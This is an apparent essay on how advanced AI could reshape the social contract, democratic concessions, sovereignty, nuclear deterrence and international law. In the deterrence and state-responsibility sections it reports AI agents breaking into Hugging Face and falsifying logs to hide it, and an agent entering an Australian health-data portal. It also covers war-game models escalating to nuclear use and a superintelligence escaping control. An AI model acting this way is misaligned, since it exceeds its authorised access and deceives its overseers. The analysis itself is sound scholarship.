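Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theorists treat two questions as one: who makes the rules and whom the rules are for. They imagine rule-makers of roughly equal power who cooperate because each expects to gain. People with severe disabilities, the citizens of poor countries and animals don't fit this description, so the theorists consider their interests late or not at all. Nussbaum starts instead from what each creature needs to live with dignity. If AI far surpassed us,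 we would all be in the position of the groups she writes about, and on her view we would still be owed justice.

This reply is convincing about what justifies a rule, but it doesn't explain what would make anyone keep it. A slave owner in 1800 had a duty to free his slaves although they couldn't defeat him, and most slave owners ignored that duty. Hobbes wrote that promises get their strength from fear of what will happen if we break them. He may be right about what makes people keep rules even if Kant is right about what people owe one another.

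Kant also claimed, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent, because good institutions would make their selfish aims check one another. This works only if the devils are about equally strong. A devil who could beat all the others combined would have no selfish reason to accept such a state. So if AI became much stronger than people, the duties Kant described would still apply, but his method for governing the selfish would fail.

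An AI might treat people justly because its developers had succeeded in making it care about justice, even if people had less power than it did. But people could not force it to go on caring, and they might be unable to correct the developers' mistakes.

### Acemoglu and Robinson's model of concessions

Another explanation for why rulers have shared power is that they needed the people they ruled as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. More than four fifths of American federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. When Sweden relied on conscripts, campaigners for wider voting rights demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". People whom rulers need can refuse to work, pay or fight, and if there are enough of them, they can also revolt.

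In "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modeled the threat of revolt to explain why European elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the Reform Act of 1832, said his aim was to prevent the need for revolution.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, an economy produces 100 units a year, of which the elite gets 70 and the people get 30. A revolt would succeed but permanently destroy part of the economy. If it destroyed half, the people would have 50 units a year afterwards, so to prevent a revolt the elite must offer them at least 20 more than they have now.

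A promise of money may not be enough, because the people can only threaten revolt in unusual years, such as during a war. Suppose this happens one year in ten. The elite has no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed, so the people expect payments only in years when they can revolt. If taxes can transfer at most 40 units a year, they can expect 40 units now and a one-in-ten chance of 40 in each later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 76 units in total, or 7.6 units every year. That would bring their income to the equivalent of 37.6 units a year, less than the 50 they could have by revolting. The vote solves this problem because it lets them set taxes in quiet years too. They can then have 70 units every year, and the elite keeps 30, whereas it would lose everything in a revolt.

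| Share of the economy a revolt destroys | People's yearly income after a revolt | Extra yearly income needed to prevent it | What the elite concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 20 | The vote |
| 60% | 40 | 10 | The vote |
| 65% | 35 | 5 | Payments in dangerous years |
| 70% or more | 30 or less | 0 | Nothing |

As revolt becomes more costly, the elite concedes less, going from democracy to occasional payments and then to nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider repression in their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In this example, if the elite needed a police force costing 45 units a year to prevent revolts, it would have 25 units left and would do better to grant the vote. If surveillance software and robots did the same job for 10 units, the elite would keep 60 and never grant the vote.

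In most rich countries the people already have the vote, so an elite would have to take it back. Suppose the elite has 30 units of income under democracy and would have 70 after a coup that did no damage. If many soldiers and officials resisted and the coup destroyed 60 per cent of the economy, the elite would end up with 28 units, less than it has under democracy. If obedient machines carried out the coup and it destroyed only 10 per cent, the elite would end up with 63.

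Job losses alone would force the elite to concede more, because people would have less to lose from a revolt. If automation lowered the labour share and cut the people's income from 30 units to 5 in an economy of 100, they would gain even from a revolt that destroyed 70 per cent of the economy. AI would remove the need for concessions only if it also made revolts likely to fail. Suppose a successful revolt destroys half of the economy and a failed one leaves the people with nothing. People who earn 30 units will revolt only if they think the chance of success is more than 60 per cent, but people who earn 5 will revolt if they think it is more than 10 per cent, so the elite needs better defences as people become poorer.

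Elites have sometimes extended the vote for reasons other than fear. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in "Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?" (2004) that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians who had to please more voters would spend less on favours for a few and more on public goods such as clean water and sewers. The elite could have this motive without any threat from the poor, but only if they lived close enough to everyone else to care about the sewers.

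### If the elite needed nobody

Carvalho doubts that elites would keep living among other people. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and custom gave him obligations to them. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food, cook and clean. The family sells nothing, so the state can't tax its sales or profits. The family also has no use for other people's education or health, and no reason to support a universal basic income.

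He also expects AI to make protest harder. He cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest. He expects people to spend more of their lives in virtual worlds too, which would distract them from politics. In the model, these changes lower the chance that a revolt succeeds.

Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. One of his precedents is the samurai, Japan's warrior class, whose skill with swords lost its value once the state had conscripts with rifles. Their later history fits his argument fairly well. In 1876 the government replaced their stipends with bonds that were worth less, and the next year its conscript army defeated a samurai rebellion. But the bonds were still some compensation, and many samurai found work as officials, teachers or policemen.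 If AI could do those jobs too, people who lost their usefulness would have no similar work to move into.

He claims that democratic institutions could break down in this way even if no company dominated the AI industry. This seems too strong. If capable AI and robots were cheap enough for every household, ordinary families could live without the elite as easily as the elite could live without them. His argument holds only if the elite keep control of something scarce, such as land, robot factories or weapons.

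The "intelligence curse", a phrase that spread in 2025, is a similar argument that compares AI with oil. In many oil-rich countries, rulers live off the oil and neglect their people, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Proponents of the argument say that modern states have educated and freed their citizens largely because doing so made the states richer and stronger than their rivals. If AI did the work instead, states would no longer gain this advantage by treating people well. Proponents accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives for a time. They mainly propose developing technology that keeps people economically useful and preventing anyone from monopolising AGI. Spreading control of AGI looks like the more durable remedy, since there is no guarantee that people will stay useful once machines can do everything more cheaply.

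"Gradual Disempowerment", which Kulveit published with five co-authors in January 2025, adds that the rulers might lose control too. States, markets and culture serve human interests partly because they can't run without human participation. As organisations hand more decisions to AI, each handover can make sense on its own, and those who refuse fall behind their competitors. Rulers could lose control this way without any AI rebelling. A minister might keep her formal authority but end up approving decisions she can't assess. Repairing one part of society would also be hard if the others had changed. For example, voters might want the government to restrain companies, but the companies could fund campaigns, and AI systems could produce most of the news voters read.

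Carvalho fears an elite that no longer answers to the public, while Kulveit and his co-authors describe how that elite could itself become a figurehead. Their mechanism is plausible, but they don't estimate how much of people's influence comes from being needed. It also matters whom the AI systems serve, because a voter with a capable and loyal AI adviser could watch the government more closely than voters can now.

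### What oil states show

Oil states are a useful comparison because political scientists have studied them for decades, though they disagree about the results. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil revenue let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mislead, because some countries were autocracies long before they found oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic.

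In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until many governments nationalised their oil industries. The dependence argument would predict this, since oil can free a ruler from his people only if he gets the money. But this finding rests on a few decades of data, and a world full of AGI would differ from those decades in more than how governments get their revenue.

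Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its government puts its oil revenue into a fund, now worth about $2 trillion, and normally aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year. It has also kept taxing its citizens heavily. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from taxpayers. But its government still needs Norwegians to teach, police the streets and run the oil platforms, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if rulers didn't need their citizens at all.

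The small Gulf monarchies come closer to such a test. Citizens of Qatar pay no income tax on their wages, and the state gives them free health care and well-paid public jobs, but they have little say in government. Kuwait had the region's strongest elected parliament until the emir suspended it in 2024. These rulers share money with citizens whose taxes they don't need, but much less power. This is worse than democracy but better than Carvalho's worst case, in which the elite leaves everyone else to die.

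The same countries show that rulers can need people's work without giving them political power. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have almost no political rights. The rulers need foreign workers in general but can deport and replace any particular one. Slave owners also needed the labor of people who had little power over them. Workers gain power only when they can collectively refuse to work and their employers can't easily replace them, so AI could weaken them long before it did all the work.

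People can also have power without being economically useful. Retired people in democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend a large part of their budgets on pensions because pensioners vote. Voting gives them this power as long as soldiers and officials obey whoever wins the election. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that an AI army might have obeyed.

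The need for human soldiers and police may therefore protect democracy more than the need for workers does. If so, a law on whose orders military AI must follow, and which orders it must refuse, would matter more than most economic policy. Carvalho's proposals include stronger competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and national AI systems for countries outside the United States. These might spread wealth and influence, but a legislature chosen partly by lot could do little if military AI obeyed only the president.

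### Whether a superintelligence could govern legitimately

An AI that treated people well and governed better than they could might still have no right to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't give anyone authority over others. Rost considers a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, such as checking that states keep their treaties. People can legally override it and must regularly renew its mandate, and it sincerely tries to do its job. Rost asks whether this arrangement meets six conditions.

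| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can stop it from interfering as it pleases | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |
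| Accountability | Someone can make it explain itself and can penalise it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

These verdicts depend on the assumption that rulers and ruled have similar kinds of minds. For example, a central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor or appoint a new one, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. All these checks need overseers who can judge how well the bank is doing. Rost argues that nobody could judge a superintelligence this way, so the checks would all fail together.

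Subsidiarity could fail even if no one abused power. If the AI did its first job well, legislators would have good reason to give it another, and then another. Each step could be democratic, but elected governments might eventually have little left to decide.

Rost's six conditions are demanding, because he counts a proposal as inadequate if it fails even one. He accepts that existing institutions don't fully meet them all, so the result doesn't show that rule by AI would be worse than what we have. The failure on resilience follows largely from his choice to study a single AI, since he thinks several AIs checking one another might avoid it.

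The legitimacy of rule by an AI depends on whether people could never follow its reasoning or only lack the tools to do so now. Even if they could never follow it, they could check some of the AI's results. Few people can see at a glance that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can judge from its record. But many political decisions are harder to check. To judge a policy meant to prevent a war, people would need to know what would have happened without it, and Rost adds that a superintelligence could influence the measures they used to judge it.

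His point about non-domination applies more widely than he suggests. He takes the condition from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. By Pettit's standard, a superintelligence that could seize control at any time would dominate people even if it held no office, so refusing to let it govern would not make them free.

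Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, deal with AI as governments and companies use it now. They treat it as something through which people exercise power, not as a ruler or a moral agent, so their work bears mainly on the danger that a few people will command it. They compare five theories:

- For Hobbes, a government is legitimate if it keeps order. Police software that reduced crime could pass this test even if it singled out some communities.
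- For John Locke, people can consent to a government by staying in the country, provided they are free to leave. This means little if they can't file taxes, prove their identity or claim benefits without using AI.
- For Jean-Jacques Rousseau, citizens must be the authors of their laws. They aren't if officials make policy by building it into software that citizens never see.
- For Rawls, the rules must be ones that people would accept without knowing their own place in society. They would not accept software that rationed health care on the basis of biased data.
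- For the libertarian Robert Nozick, it is enough that nobody violates anyone's property or agreements. A company could meet this condition and still control people's access to jobs and credit.

Chung and Schiff conclude that no single theory is adequate and propose a hybrid that draws on each, including clear responsibility from Hobbes and fairness from Rawls. The theories don't combine easily, because Rawls relies on what people would agree to under fair conditions and Nozick denies that such imaginary agreements can justify anything. A government could still adopt the practical measures that Chung and Schiff suggest, such as surveying patients when hospitals use AI to decide whom to treat first, and giving citizens a period to challenge new rules in tax software. These measures would help a government that wanted its citizens' approval find out whether they approved, but it would have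 much less reason to ask if it no longer needed their work, taxes or obedience.

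## Sovereignty, deterrence and treaties between states that rely on AI

A government that no longer needed its citizens would still have to deal with other governments. Each state claims sovereignty, the final authority to make and suspend rules in its territory, and no world police force punishes states that break agreements. States restrain one another mainly through treaties and through threats, which strategists call deterrence. These arrangements developed among states run by humans, and most theorists take this for granted.

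### Sovereignty without a non-human rival

In *Sovereignty and the UFO* (2008), the political scientists Wendt and Duvall question the assumption that only humans can be sovereign by asking why governments ignore UFOs. They point out that people fight bitterly over who should be sovereign, but the contenders are always human. For thousands of years, people believed that gods and Nature had a share in ruling the world. Modern states can collect taxes and raise armies partly because nobody sees a non-human rival for their citizens' loyalty. If God visibly appeared on Earth, it isn't obvious whether people would still obey the state.

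Their explanation of why states ignore UFOs goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has shown that every UFO has an ordinary explanation, so some could be alien craft.
2. Aliens who could reach Earth might be able to conquer it. Even friendly ones would create pressure for a world government, which would threaten the identity of separate states.
3. Aliens might be far more intelligent than people and able to make and suspend rules themselves. Animals pose no such challenge, because superior intelligence long ago put them "beneath" human rule.
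4. A state that investigated seriously would have to admit that human rule might not be final, so officials treat the question as ridiculous.

In "The Truth is Out There", a 2008 blog post on Good Authority, the political scientist Henry Farrell objected that Wendt and Duvall offer no direct evidence that worries about sovereignty lead governments to ignore UFOs. Governments also ignore astrology and the claim, published in a respectable journal, that Transcendental Meditation reduces war, although neither threatens human rule. And the United States spent years funding SETI, the search for radio signals from alien civilisations, which by their argument should have been just as unthinkable.

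In their reply, Duvall and Wendt conceded that their explanation was unproven and said they had meant to propose a theory, not test one. They also answered that SETI looks for aliens too far away to threaten anyone's rule. This is a fair answer about SETI, but it leaves the theory without support, and later events have counted against it. In 2022 the Pentagon set up an office to investigate UFO sightings, and the American government's authority didn't noticeably suffer.

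There is no comparable taboo on AI, which governments discuss constantly. But the claim that a far more intelligent agent would unsettle human sovereignty doesn't depend on the taboo, and some of it applies to AI. The main difference from aliens is that people make and own AI. It runs in data centres on some state's territory, where officials can tax it, regulate it or cut off its power. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes states as seeking sovereignty both over AI, as when the European Union regulates foreign technology firms, and through AI, as when governments use it for surveillance. Both aims tie states to the companies that own the technology. A French government commission worried that France's lag in AI was undermining its sovereignty. So far, then, AI has moved authority between groups of humans. Another difference is that each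 state has a reason to want its own AI, whereas aliens might push states to unite.

Wendt and Duvall's argument about emergencies also applies to AI. They adopt the German jurist Carl Schmitt's view that the sovereign is whoever decides when normal law no longer applies. Suppose a president may postpone an election during a major cyberattack, and only an AI system can detect one. The president signs the decree, but the system's report determines the decision, and no official can check it. Unlike the arrival of aliens, which everyone would notice, a state's loss of sovereignty to AI could happen through the gradual handovers that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

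### What deterrence assumes

A state deters an attack by threatening to impose a cost larger than the attacker's gain. Nuclear deterrence usually relies on four assumptions:

- The attacker's leaders fear death and the ruin of their country.
- The victim can tell who attacked.
- The victim's leaders have time to decide on a response.
- Enough of the victim's weapons survive to carry it out.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has a 95 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, a 90 per cent chance of keeping enough weapons and a 60 per cent chance of deciding to use them in time, the attacker's expected loss is 51, which is enough to deter the attack. If AI cut those chances to 40, 50 and 40 per cent, the expected loss would be only 8, less than the gain from attacking. Because the probabilities multiply, deterrence can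 fail even if no single assumption fails outright.

The figure of 100 depends on what the attacker's leaders have to lose. An AI system with copies in several countries would lose little if a missile destroyed one data centre. It could be deterred without feeling fear if it gave great weight to something its opponents could destroy. But they would have to know what that was, which is hard if they don't understand the system. As long as human leaders make the final decision, their own fear can still deter them, though an AI adviser might persuade them that they could win safely.

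Attributing a software attack is much harder than attributing a ballistic missile, whose launch site satellites can detect. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A government could also run a model from another country on rented servers in a third. AI would help investigators too, so attribution won't necessarily get harder overall. But investigators may sometimes correctly conclude that no government ordered the attack, which leaves nobody for a threat of retaliation to deter.

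Leaders already have little time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. If AI could disable a country's command network in seconds, its leaders might let machines respond without waiting for someone like Petrov. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. The experiments measured how people perceive such threats, not how the machines would behave. Having less control would also make it harder for people to stop an automated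 response to a false alarm.

Countries can retaliate after a nuclear attack mainly because their submarines are hard to find. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9 per cent. This falls to 65 per cent if the attacker's chance rises to 90 per cent, and to 10 per cent if it rises to 99 per cent. AI would therefore have to be extremely good at finding submarines before an attack looked safe, and the defender could use AI to build better decoys. However, these figures assume that finding one submarine doesn't make the others easier to find. A single breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet, and its owner might not know.

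### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Most work on AI and deterrence asks how AI would change nuclear strategy. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) instead proposes deterring states from seeking dominance through AI. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and their reasoning is roughly as follows:

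1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals therefore have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeds or fails.
3. They can sabotage it, first through spies and cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing data centres.
4. A state that expects this won't try for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they suggest making clear which acts would provoke which responses, and building data centres away from cities so that an attack on a data centre would kill fewer people.

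The proposal has an advantage over nuclear deterrence because a threat of sabotage is easier to believe. Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, retaliating won't bring it back, so an attacker may doubt that the survivors would do it. Sabotage would still stop the project. States can also begin with small, deniable acts of sabotage, whereas it is hard to use nuclear weapons on a small scale.

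But sabotage has to work almost every time to deter a bid for dominance. If success is worth ten times what a state spends on the bid, the bid is worth making unless sabotage has at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. States could also make sabotage harder by spreading their computing over many sites or burying it underground. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is misleading, because nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate, while this proposal relies on a threat to attack first, possibly against a nuclear power.

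The saboteur also has to know when to act. Suppose war would mean a loss of 200 for the saboteur, and being dominated a loss of 80. If bombing a rival's data centres carries a 30 per cent chance of war, the expected loss is 60, so bombing makes sense only if the saboteur is more than 75 per cent sure that the project would otherwise lead to dominance. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025) that rivals could easily misjudge this, because progress may come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. They might bomb a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. If AI research began to speed itself up, they might also have very little time to act after becoming sure.

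Even if the threat of sabotage works, it can only postpone the problem. A state that built and kept control of a superintelligence could probably defend its data centres, and it would then be too late for its rivals to stop it. The proposal is most useful if states use the extra time to reach agreements that don't depend on the threat of sabotage.

### Nuclear crises with AI models in charge

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling regarded this restraint as a convention. He argued that "no nuclear weapons" is a limit everyone can recognise, while "only a few small ones" invites argument about how many and how small. States with opposed interests don't fit Lewis's definition of a convention well, but each has kept to the rule partly because it expects others to. If governments come to rely on AI for military advice, whether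 the rule survives will depend partly on whether the AI treats it as binding.

Payne tested this by having three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced what they would do and privately chose their actual move. They moved at the same time and had 30 options, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

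The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical weapons | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

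Both of the all-out wars listed for GPT-5.2 in the last column came from the accident rule, after the model had chosen something less extreme, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as choices. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. The models mostly stopped short of all-out war, but they did use nuclear weapons, which no human leader has done in war since 1945. Payne concludes that the taboo on nuclear weapons did nothing to stop them from escalating.

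The models also never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest option they chose was to return to their starting position, which they did in 6.9 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won three quarters of its games. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from the effect of the scenarios' stories. Still, past restraint was a poor guide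 once the circumstances changed, and a convention depends on each side being able to predict what the other will do.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, each run eight imaginary countries at once. All five also showed some tendency to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This tendency is less likely to be a quirk of one model because it has appeared in systems from several developers, two years apart. Rivera's models are now mainly of historical interest, though, and Payne's three may soon be too.

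Payne's games may not show how the models would act in a real war, because nobody dies in a game and the models may have treated it as a contest to win. Each game produced a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. A player who can choose nuclear weapons from a menu, without real consequences, will probably use them more readily than a president would. Payne accepts that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason.

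Human players are the best comparison for language models in war games, since they also know the game isn't real. In "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" (2018), Reid Pauly found that American officials and officers who played Cold War games were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were considerably more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated crisis. So the artificial setting can't explain the whole difference between models and people. But no humans played Payne's own game, and its rules might have made them more aggressive too.

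The objection is weaker if governments use AI only for advice. A defence ministry that asked a model for options in a crisis would give it a written description and get a written recommendation, much as Payne did. The model would have no more at stake than in the game. A human leader could reject the advice, but might have only a few minutes to do so.

### State responsibility for an agent that no state sent

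Nuclear restraint has never depended much on courts, but many other relations between states depend on law. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in "International Law Does Not Compute" (2019), distinguishes three things that AI could do to it:

- Development: states adapt the law, for instance by adding rules for cases it didn't foresee.
- Displacement: states handle the matter in some other way, such as through automated systems, and use the law less.
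- Destruction: the law stays on the books, but it fits the new situation so badly, or states have so little reason to keep it, that it stops working.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health data, according to a brief VOA report. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for an act only if the act breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it. The conduct of a state's officials is attributable to it, even when they exceed their instructions, and so is the conduct of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. OpenAI is a private company, and no government directed the agent. Australia could therefore pursue the company, but it had no claim against the United States for the intrusion itself. It could have demanded reparation from the United States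 if an American official had broken into the portal.

An injured state might have another kind of claim. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. But a government that doesn't require AI companies to report incidents will often not know about them. Reporting rules would keep it informed but also make it easier to blame, which gives governments a perverse reason to avoid them.

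Developing the law here is quite feasible, because states have solved a similar problem before. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for damage on the ground caused by any object that it launches or that someone else launches from its territory, even if no one was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. A treaty could make states liable in the same way for AI agents that companies run from their territory. Countries with large AI industries would pay most of the cost and might refuse to sign, although the main space powers were in a similar position in 1972 and did sign.

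Under displacement, Australia might never raise such a case with Washington. Its AI systems could detect the intruder and shut it out, while OpenAI's systems sent the logs and an offer of compensation. This would be quicker than diplomacy, and it might be enough for minor intrusions. But it would work best for countries with good AI systems and something to offer the company, whereas the law of state responsibility at least gives small states the same claims as large ones.

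The law could collapse if states learned to exploit the gap. A government that wanted to attack a rival could arrange for a company's AI agent to do it and then call the attack an accident. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice would attribute a private group's acts to a state only with proof that the state had effective control of the particular operation. Such control was hard to prove for rebels, and it would be harder to prove for software that might really have acted unprompted. The more often agents did act unprompted, the more believable the claim of an accident would become.

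While every AI agent has a developer with a home country, treaties still seem most likely to hold that country responsible for the agent. A treaty could still make a state, such as the developer's home country, pay for harm done by a superintelligence that had escaped its owners and ran on servers in forty countries, but the payment would not restrain the AI. The law of state responsibility works by giving governments reasons to control what happens on their territory, so it has little effect once they can't.

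### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI, held what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as their first dialogue on AI, within their existing trade consultations. Days later, after a summit in Washington, they announced regular talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, agree on almost everything except the name of the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

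In November, the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. The details are still open. One expert told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Another expected it to cover only serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Australian intrusion would probably qualify under the first expert's description but might not under the second's, and a channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia in either case.

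The closest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after some messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Rivals can agree on such a channel relatively easily, because neither wants a war by mistake or has to give up any weapons. Agreeing on one is close to a coordination problem in Lewis's sense.

A warning is useful only if the other side believes it, and a deliberate attacker could also claim that its attack was an accident. But an attacker would be unlikely to send an early warning that helps the victim stop the intrusion, because that would ruin the attack. Warnings that arrive before the damage is done should therefore be much more believable than apologies afterwards, which gives both governments a reason to make companies report quickly. The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, China's defence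 minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The United States and China have made less progress on limiting their own AI. On 16 November, the American government restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. One former American official thought the September results might already be close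 to the most that the two countries' relations allow.

A treaty that limited AI would be harder to keep because a state might gain more by cheating than by complying. Suppose that keeping the treaty is worth 10 a year to each side, or 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. A cheater gains 30 a year until the other side finds out, and nothing after that. If discovery takes three years, cheating is worth 81, so both sides do better to comply. If it takes four years, cheating is worth 103. If faster AI research raises the cheater's gain to 60 a year, two years of cheating are worth 114, so inspectors would have to discover it within a year. The same treaty therefore needs quicker inspection as AI improves, and a cheater who gained lasting dominance before being discovered would have no reason to fear discovery.

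The most ambitious promise so far is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), while Chinese state media reported a more general call by Xi for human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still involved. The promise would also be very hard to verify, because the satellites that count missile silos can't show whether the officer inside understood the machine's recommendation.

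## How to test theories on AI agents and on history

Nobody can yet watch a superintelligence keep a treaty, hire a worker or respect a deed. But researchers can run experiments on the AI agents that already buy and sell, and they can study past dealings between people of very unequal strength. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because present AI agents are far weaker than a superintelligence and the strong parties in history were all human. A good comparison meets three criteria:

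- The premise in doubt has to vary. Oil states are useful because some rulers need their taxpayers much less than others do. Payne's simulated nuclear crises can't show by themselves that AI is more warlike than people, because no people played his game.
- The gap in ability has to be comparable, because a conclusion can reverse at a threshold. In Thompson's formula, for example, even a patient AI stops taxing people and seizes everything once that would earn it more each year. Any number of cases below the threshold would give no warning of this.
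- Nobody should have picked the case for its ending. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents for an AI takeover, since a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions. But in 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men with similar weapons into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Horses are a similar choice. Machines never replaced cattle, and there are now about 1.5 billion of them, though few people would envy them.

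### When AI behaves like the agent of the textbooks

The agent in an economics textbook has a goal and picks the best available way to reach it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that developers build AI on the same principle, since training pushes a system towards the actions that best achieve an objective. Winning at Go is a complete objective and easy to check, so a system trained to do it should come close to the textbook agent. Language models are also trained on economics textbooks, which may help them imitate that agent.

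The objective is much less clear for an agent that runs errands or a business, because it is the product of several stages:

1. Developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text.
2. They adjust it to give answers that human raters would score highly, or that fit a list of written principles.
3. The company that deploys it adds instructions, which users usually can't see.

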